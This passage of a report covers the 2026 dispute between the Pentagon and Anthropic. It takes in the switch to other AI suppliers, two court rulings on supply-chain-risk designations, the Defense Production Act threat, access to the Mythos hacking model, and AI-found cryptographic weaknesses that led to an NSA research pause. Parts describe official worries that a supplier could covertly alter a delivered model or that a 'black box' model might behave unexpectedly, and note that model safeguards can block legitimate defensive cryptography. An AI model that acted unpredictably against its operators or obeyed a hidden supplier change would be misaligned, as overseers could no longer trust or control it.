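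Google can do little to check whether the Pentagon follows its advice. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so the company cannot see prompts or answers, and it has not described any arrangement like OpenAI's cleared staff. A spokesperson told Axios that Google remained committed to the "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could also argue that its main rivals had accepted similar terms and that the Pentagon had tried to exclude the one holdout from military work.

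The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that only this policy could guarantee that Google would avoid such harms. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with almost 4,000 against Maven in 2018, and this time management did not give way. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement.

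Employees had less influence than in 2018 for several reasons. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had made resignation a weaker threat. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company had not told them it was negotiating. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

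Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg saw showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google will thus supply a general-purpose model that others might use in a weapon, but is reluctant to build the weapon's controls itself. It made a similar distinction in early 2019, when it agreed to rent ordinary servers to the company taking over its work on Maven. The distinction limits what Google's engineers work on, but does little to limit what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

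### Eight suppliers on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, a War Department press release announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which had bought xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Oracle joined a few hours after the first seven, and that some of the others were still working out the details of their contracts. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying.

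It is unclear whether the word "operational" changes anything. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use". Unless the contracts become public, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight kept a limit beyond the law, except in the passages of OpenAI's and Google's contracts that are already known.

Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had sought open-source models as well as proprietary ones. Open models suit a buyer that fears interference, because their developers cannot switch them off. Any company that later asks for a written limit also has less leverage, since the Pentagon can turn to eight others on the list.

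### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days, starting in March 2026, to remove Anthropic's products. US forces were using Claude in the war on Iran at the time. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected to need over a month just to begin replacing the products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

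A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple. Rebuilding everything people have set up around the old one is slow. For example, an analyst's instructions to Claude may give poorer results with another model, and someone has to test each replacement before officers rely on it.

Michael said in June that about two-thirds of the move was complete, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On September 10 he put it at about 90% and said that Palantir's Maven Smart System had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, about two months behind schedule because Claude was built into so many systems (정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC). The delay looks shorter when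 measured against the original plan to finish by the end of August, or against the September 29 deadline that MeriTalk gave for Pentagon offices and contractors.

Michael told reporters in September that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes from month to month and a single supplier might fall behind. With several suppliers, the Pentagon could have lost Claude with far less disruption.

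Michael also claimed that officers who used Maven liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and having led the fight with Anthropic, he had an interest in calling the change a success.

Staff elsewhere in the department were less satisfied. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the network for unclassified work, only on August 31, after months of security tests. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not run inside an email inbox or let the official build agents, and those limits would have slowed Claude too.

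## The court rulings on the Anthropic ban, March–November 2026

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, 2026, winning one and losing the other. In August a district judge in San Francisco threw out one of the Pentagon's two designations, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and barred agencies from carrying out President Trump's order to stop using Claude. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, but they differed over whether it could also declare Anthropic a security risk.

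### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and a challenger must go to a different court for each. Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
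| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that the agency buys, more broadly |
| Warning to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
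| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, for example by hiding a harmful function in it, to spy on, disrupt or degrade the system. Section 4713 uses much of the same language but covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The government can meet that standard more easily, because a supplier can manipulate its own product without being an adversary.

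Both laws require the head of the department to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Both also require notice to Congress. Pentagon rules for Section 3252 add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Under Section 4713, the supplier normally gets a chance to respond first, but the department head may postpone that step for an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth did.

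Neither law lets the Pentagon tell contractors what software to use in their other work. The Justice Department read Section 3252 even more narrowly in the San Francisco case. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that only under some other power. On this reading, the designation mainly kept Anthropic from being a formal subcontractor.

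Section 3252 has no special route for a challenge like Anthropic's, so the company sued in its home district under the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts review agency actions. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Three appeals judges then review the agency's decision, with no trial court hearing the case first.

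### The March injunction

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. To show how broad the president's order was, the court noted that it would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website (Northern District of California, 2026).

The injunction returned both sides to their position before the posts of February 27. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. Lin delayed the order for a week so that the government could appeal, and the Justice Department filed its notice on April 2, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). But the government never asked for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit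 had ruled. The government therefore complied with the injunction for five months, which later weakened its argument that lifting the ban would endanger national security.

### What Judge Lin decided in August

Lin heard the parties again on July 30, a hearing that Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, followed live. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without trial for cases in which the parties don't dispute the facts that matter, on every claim but one. By then the government had given up a good deal:

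- It offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a model after delivery.
- It accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.
- It said it feared secret changes to future models whatever the contract allowed.
- It agreed that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings.

What remained, in the reading of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

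To prove that the government had retaliated against its speech, Anthropic had to show that the speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government did not contest that its measures would deter speech, but argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin replied that the company had been discussing the proper limits on government use of AI, a matter of public concern, and that the Supreme Court had protected speech in contract talks before.

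She relied on officials' own writing to establish the motive. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

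The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found that it had not proved this, because the Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years, praised Claude and given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance.

The evidence about timing is weaker than she made it sound. Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a public criticism and the company's answer to an ultimatum that expired the next day, so it is impossible to tell from the date whether the criticism or the answer provoked Hegseth. The memo is better evidence, because Michael himself listed the press coverage as a reason. But he also listed the company's contract terms, the supposed approval role and the question about a live operation, and a judge could reasonably believe that these alone would have been enough.

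The government also asked for the looser test that courts apply when it acts as an employer or a buyer, since an employer may discipline staff for some things that the government may not punish citizens for. Lin held that the government was not acting as a buyer, because the ban covered every agency and reached into dealings between private companies, and that Anthropic would win even under the looser test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

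Due process under the Fifth Amendment usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something a person or company has a right to. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this protection, but damage to reputation combined with the loss of a legal right does. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a Wisconsin law under which officials posted the names of heavy drinkers and no one could sell them alcohol. Anthropic had similarly lost a right, the right to compete for federal work. Lin also cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which gave the Chinese company Hesai the same protection against the label "Chinese military company".

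She found that advance notice would have mattered because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have cleared up. The government cited national security but showed no emergency. It decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could have delayed installing one while it heard from Anthropic.

Section 3252 concerns threats from an "adversary", and Lin read it as a law about covert acts such as sabotage or hacking. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions describe the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Michael had argued that restrictive terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin answered that a supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms. If distrust were enough, the Pentagon could designate any supplier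 that annoyed it.

**Procedure.** Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. He explained that a reorganisation in 2025 had moved the work to his office, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. He sent identical notices to six congressional committees and did not discuss any there either. An obvious less intrusive measure was to end the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government said this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised that problem in his memo.

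Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext, partly because Michael finished his memo only after Hegseth had announced the result. She also noted that in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and that news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

**Contractors' other dealings.** Government lawyers argued that Hegseth's ban had no legal effect because he plainly lacked the power to impose it. Yet he never withdrew it, and in March the government refused to accept an order blocking it. Lin noted that law firms had already advised contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by not renewing contracts. She was right to treat the ban as real, because a contractor with billions at stake will not test whether Hegseth meant it.

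The court ruled that nine departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had broken a law against imposing sanctions without legal authority. Five others, including NASA, won on that claim because the record showed they had taken only interim steps.

Anthropic also argued that Trump had violated the separation of powers because he had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim because, under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. The loss mattered little to the company, since she had already found that the same order violated its rights to free speech and due process. But the ruling leaves open how far a president may go in telling agencies what to buy when the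 motive isn't retaliation.

Lin cancelled the designation, granted a permanent injunction and refused a seven-day delay. The government may still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

In the second case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the judges considered it. The court refused on April 8 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A court deciding on a stay considers who is likely to win and who would be harmed in the meantime. The judges called the legal questions novel and difficult, found almost no precedent, and based their decision only on the harm.

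The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they questioned how much, since Amodei had said that the designation would not affect most customers and had told staff that the public saw the company as "the heroes". They called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The judges weighed that against the war with Iran. A stay would force the military to keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor" in the middle of a conflict, and they gave several reasons why this would be a serious burden. Anthropic barred uses that the Pentagon had recently called essential. The Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates to Claude, which has built-in safeguards against uses Anthropic considers harmful. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about a military use that the Pentagon thought the existing policy allowed,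 and Amodei had accused the department of "straight up lies". The judges added that they do not lightly override the military on national security.

This ruling decided who should bear the risk for a few months, and the judges said that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges". They expedited the case and told both sides to address whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the Pentagon had taken any specific purchasing action that the court could review, and whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

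### The ruling of September 25

At the argument on May 19, two of the three judges seemed to lean towards the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the decision a "spectacular overreach".

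The court then asked for more briefs. On June 4 Anthropic reported that it had received the government's decision on reconsidering the designation, and the court soon combined the company's second petition with its first, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could now say that it had reconsidered the matter, which may have weakened the complaint that it had acted before hearing from Anthropic.

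On September 25 the court denied both petitions by two votes to one, in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined. They held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that the continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, was a risk of the kind the law covers (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). They took the department's reasons largely from Michael's four-page memo, which Lin had found thin. In a passage quoted by the Clearinghouse, Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution. The majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

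That holding disposed of Anthropic's free speech and due process claims as well as its reading of the statute. The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) helps explain why. It begins with Anthropic's refusal to relax "contractual prohibitions" and the department's subsequent exclusion of its product. The April order had likewise named Anthropic's refusal of contract terms as the "impetus" for the designation. On that account, the Pentagon was responding to the refusal, and the company's public statements were incidental.

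The government's case is stronger than the word "blacklist" suggests. The Pentagon has to decide whom to trust before anything goes wrong, and it may not be able to prove a danger before harm is done. Anthropic trains Claude to follow values the company writes, nobody can fully inspect the result, and the company had just told the Pentagon that it considered some lawful missions unacceptable. A cautious official could call that a risk without thinking anyone was disloyal.

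Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. At the argument, she expressed a view close to Lin's, that Hegseth had overreached.

Others have criticised the majority's reading of the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. The trade group CCIA, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Defenders of the majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" rather than the narrower term "adversary" found in the 2010 law.

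### The same facts in two courts

The courts disagreed partly because they ruled on different laws. The law Lin ruled on refers to adversaries, while the one before the D.C. Circuit refers to any person, so they could both be right about what the designations required. But the free speech and due process claims were much the same in both courts, so the different laws can't explain the whole disagreement.

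Anthropic has no access to models it has delivered. Lin thought this had destroyed the Pentagon's case, but the appeals judges gave more weight to the fact that Anthropic trains each replacement, and to the possibility that Claude might behave unexpectedly even if nobody interfered. Both descriptions of the technology are accurate. Lin's answer to the worry about unexpected behavior was that the Pentagon tests every new model and that the worry applies equally to all the other suppliers. The second point is the hardest for the government, because if unpredictability is the danger, OpenAI's and Google's models share it, and only Anthropic's attitude set it apart.

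The rulings also differed on the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about. Lin saw one unexplained question, after which Amodei gave an assurance that the company had no objection, and the company did not try to stop anything. The April order treated the episode as a disagreement about military operations. Michael's account is too vague to settle which reading is closer to the truth, so the outcome depended on who got the benefit of the doubt.

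The outcome in each court depended on how much it deferred to the military. Both courts said they owed the military respect on national security, but Lin held that officials still had to give her a concrete reason to suspect sabotage, and found none. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon's conclusion had enough support, which is a low bar when the conclusion is a prediction about a new technology.

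Lin was also reviewing broader measures than the D.C. Circuit was. Her case covered the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and their breadth was some of her best evidence of a wish to punish. The designation before the D.C. Circuit covered only work for the Pentagon, so it looks much more like a customer changing suppliers. If Hegseth had issued only that designation, without the posts, Anthropic's retaliation claim would have been considerably weaker.

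### The position in November 2026

On September 4, after Lin's judgment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". Michael responded that the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). He was right because Lin had cancelled only the Section 3252 designation, and the D.C. Circuit had never suspended the other designation.

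On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also cites the ruling's conflict with Lin's judgment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company's main warning is that American firms could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon. The Pentagon would not comment.

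By November 20, the full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but this case is a better candidate than most because the panel was split and another court reached a conflicting judgment.

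The government was expected to appeal Lin's August judgment in San Francisco (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The September ruling did not overturn that judgment, because the D.C. Circuit has no authority over a court in California. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude, and contractors may use it in work that isn't for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon may exclude it. Anthropic still faces the risk that the head of any other agency could make a finding under Section 4713 and cite the September ruling.

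### The threat nobody carried out

Hegseth had also threatened on February 24 to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits. He never invoked the act, so no court has decided whether it would have allowed him to do this.

The act lets the president put government orders ahead of others and require firms to accept them if they serve the national defence. The Pentagon uses these powers constantly, on about 300,000 orders a year by its own estimate. Few suppliers object, because a maker of engine parts, for example, sells the army the same part it sells everyone else, and only the order of delivery changes. Wilfully refusing such an order is a crime, and a firm that complies is protected from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delayed.

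The Pentagon wanted Claude on different terms, not sooner. The case for using the Defense Production Act begins with its broad wording, which covers services as well as goods and any firm the president finds capable of doing the work, as Anthropic plainly was. The two limits in Claude Gov were written terms, so an order could have removed them without anyone changing the model. The government could also cite March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators.

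Anthropic would have had good replies. General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with a partner, so its order did not force it to do something it opposed. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have said that every customer accepts a usage policy and that it has never sold Claude for autonomous weapons. The government would have answered that the company had already loosened its policy for the Pentagon, so those terms were negotiable. Anthropic would also have quoted Hegseth, who told Amodei that he had many other vendors. His remark makes the order look unnecessary, though the act largely lets the president decide what is needed.

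An order to retrain Claude would have a much weaker legal basis, because it would demand a product that did not exist. Congress wrote the act to decide who gets a product first, and included nothing about making a firm redesign a product in a way the firm considers unsafe. Anthropic could also argue, as Apple did against the FBI, that forcing engineers to write code forces them to speak. A court might well avoid that question by reading the act narrowly.

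If the act did not reach that far, the president probably could not rely on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a steelworkers' strike. The Defense Production Act then included a power to take property, but the government considered its procedure too slow and relied on the president's constitutional powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, holding that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress had considered and rejected this kind of seizure in 1947.

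Justice Robert Jackson added the explanation that judges now use most. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and smallest when Congress has opposed it. An order under the Defense Production Act would be easier to defend than Truman's, because Congress authorised priority orders, and the dispute would be about how far that permission extends. Taking the model's weights would be harder to justify, since Congress let the act's seizure power lapse in 1953.

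In San Francisco, Anthropic relied on the steel case for the claim it lost. A president has more freedom to tell his own agencies to stop buying something, as Trump did, than to take over private companies' mills, as Truman did. The threat to use the Defense Production Act helped the company more than the precedent did. Lin cited the threat as evidence that Hegseth had never believed Anthropic to be a saboteur, because three days before he announced the designation, he had been ready to declare its product essential to national security.

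## Disputes over who may use a model, 2025–2026

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. By the end of April the White House wanted the government to have wider access to the company's newest model, and fewer private organisations to have it than Anthropic planned. A home state may have consistent reasons for making both demands at once.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

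In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, but attackers can usually act sooner. They need only one machine that nobody has updated, while a software maker has to write a fix, test it and wait for customers to install it, which may take months.

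Anthropic instead gave selected organisations early access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that runs much of the internet. More than 40 other organisations also got access. The launch partners all have their headquarters in the United States, but people everywhere use their products. Fixes to those products therefore also protect users abroad, although Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software to check first.

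Anthropic told Axios that it had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, on what Mythos could do. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model. CISA did not have access, although its job is close to the purpose of Glasswing. The reason is unclear.

Two sources told Axios that the NSA had access to a new Anthropic product. Judge Lin's March injunction had freed civilian agencies, such as NASA, to use the company's models. But the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, where one supply chain risk designation still stood and staff were removing Anthropic's products, so adopting a new one seems to conflict with that removal.

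The government could answer that trying a model under supervision is less risky than building it into weapons and command systems, which would explain some of the NSA's use. But an agency that believed Anthropic was a "hostile party", as Michael described it, would hesitate to run the company's most capable hacking tool at all.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether Glasswing's limit to defensive work applied to the NSA's use of Mythos, because the terms of the agency's access are not public. The NSA protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and Mythos could help with both. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov already allowed offensive cyber operations.

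### The White House objects to wider access

Amodei went to the White House on April 17, and both sides called the meeting constructive. The administration was seeking wider access to Mythos at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Axios reported that by April 29 officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models. But the designation remained in place, and Michael was still insisting on it in September.

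The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more private organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal reported the opposition, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An unnamed official gave Bloomberg the same account, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

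The White House's security objection extended Anthropic's own reasoning. Each additional organisation can use the model to repair its software, but it also adds staff who might leak the model's findings or let an intruder use their account. Anthropic thought the benefit still outweighed the risk at 120 organisations, but the White House disagreed. The government knows more about foreign spies, while Anthropic knows more about the model and the applicants. Neither published evidence to justify a particular number of organisations.

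The objection about computing capacity is different because it is commercial. Mythos runs on a limited supply of chips, so officials may have feared that new customers would slow the service for the government. A large customer may reasonably ask for priority, but that is harder to justify when it delays repairs to other people's software.

The reports describe the White House telling Anthropic that it disagreed, and mention no legal order. Six weeks later, in June, the Commerce Department used a formal power, issuing a directive that required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable. Anthropic could in principle have gone ahead in April and accepted the government's displeasure, but doing so after the directive would have risked breaking the law.

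### The weaknesses in cryptography

A lab can also use a model to discover something that a government wants kept secret, such as a weakness in encryption. Websites, banks and messaging services protect data with methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve in a practical amount of time. A weakness is a way to solve such a problem in fewer steps than experts thought necessary. Such a weakness may leave the method safe for decades or make it useless.

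On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

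The government had known for months, according to VandeHei (2026), whose *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* dates the private talks to the summer. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected. The labs had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This account is more alarming than the joint statement, though the two are compatible if the computing power required is very large.

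On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In its guidance, the agency told them to remove several widely used algorithms but, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those algorithms.

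Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new and valid, and that his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). British banks use the same cryptography as American ones, yet Britain depended on the United States for its information. Countries without such close intelligence ties to the United States may have had only press reports.

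The disclosure also caused confusion. Anthropic had published separate papers on November 30 about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards, and many readers mixed up the two findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the process messy and describes increasingly dire speculation in the absence of clear information.

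Some of that speculation came from specialists. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret finding might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. To them it can mean that an attack takes less work than the designers promised, even if the attack is still far too slow to use.

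If Valsorda is right, the NSA revealed part of the secret by telling people how to protect themselves. That is hard to avoid, because the NSA can't give useful advice without naming what to replace. Withholding the method still makes sense. Microsoft can fix a software flaw with an update, but an old algorithm with a mathematical weakness can't be repaired. Operators have to replace it in every browser, bank card and server that uses it, which takes years, and an attacker with the method could use it throughout that time. However, operators who don't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which systems to change first. Soghoian worries that a panicked migration will cost more than a planned one and cause outages.

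### A flaw that a spy agency could use

An intelligence agency may want to exploit a weakness that a company wants everyone to fix. The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and foreign armies and ministries often use the same algorithms as American banks. If one of those algorithms is weak, a company with customers in many countries wants them all to replace it quickly, while the NSA has an interest in Americans replacing it before its targets do.

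These disputes have a precedent in the 1970s, when IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They made the standard resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained the history in 1994. Users of the American standard were safe from the attack throughout, but for about 15 years designers elsewhere could unknowingly build ciphers that were easier to break for anyone who knew the technique.

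Such secrecy led to harm in a later case. The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it to break into computers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool, and a month later attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many users had not installed it. Brad Smith blamed governments for stockpiling flaws, a practice his proposed Digital Geneva Convention would have ended.

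In 2026 at least two labs independently found weaknesses within a few months, so the agency was not the only one to know. A lab in another country might well find them too, and the joint statement stressed that not all research labs are American. This weakens the case for keeping such a flaw secret for spying, since the agency could not expect to keep it to itself for long. A flaw kept secret to protect the public may also become known before everyone has changed algorithms.

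The NSA does not appear to have tried to keep the flaw for itself so far. According to VandeHei, it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected. But an agency can urge its own side to stop using the vulnerable encryption and still read the messages of anyone who is slow to do so, including messages it recorded years ago. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and it could do the same to them. No public evidence shows that it has used the labs' findings this way. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the labs did, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

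The US government handles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or withhold it. Officials deliberate in secret, and a company that reports a flaw to them has no vote. Its one safeguard, which IBM gave up, is that it can publish what it found.

### The research pause and the proposed rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two sources in a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but was unsure whether every lab had complied.

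The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules. Reuters could not determine whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. The proposals include:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- steps to limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in algorithms;
- a "first look" for the NSA at any significant finding.

The labs have already accepted much of the second proposal, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they are increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But legitimate cryptographers test algorithms by attacking them, so these safeguards will sometimes block defensive work too.

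A clearance requirement would affect the labs' staff most. The US government generally grants clearances only to citizens, and AI labs employ many foreign researchers. Clearance holders also accept lasting limits on what they may publish. Reuters notes that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

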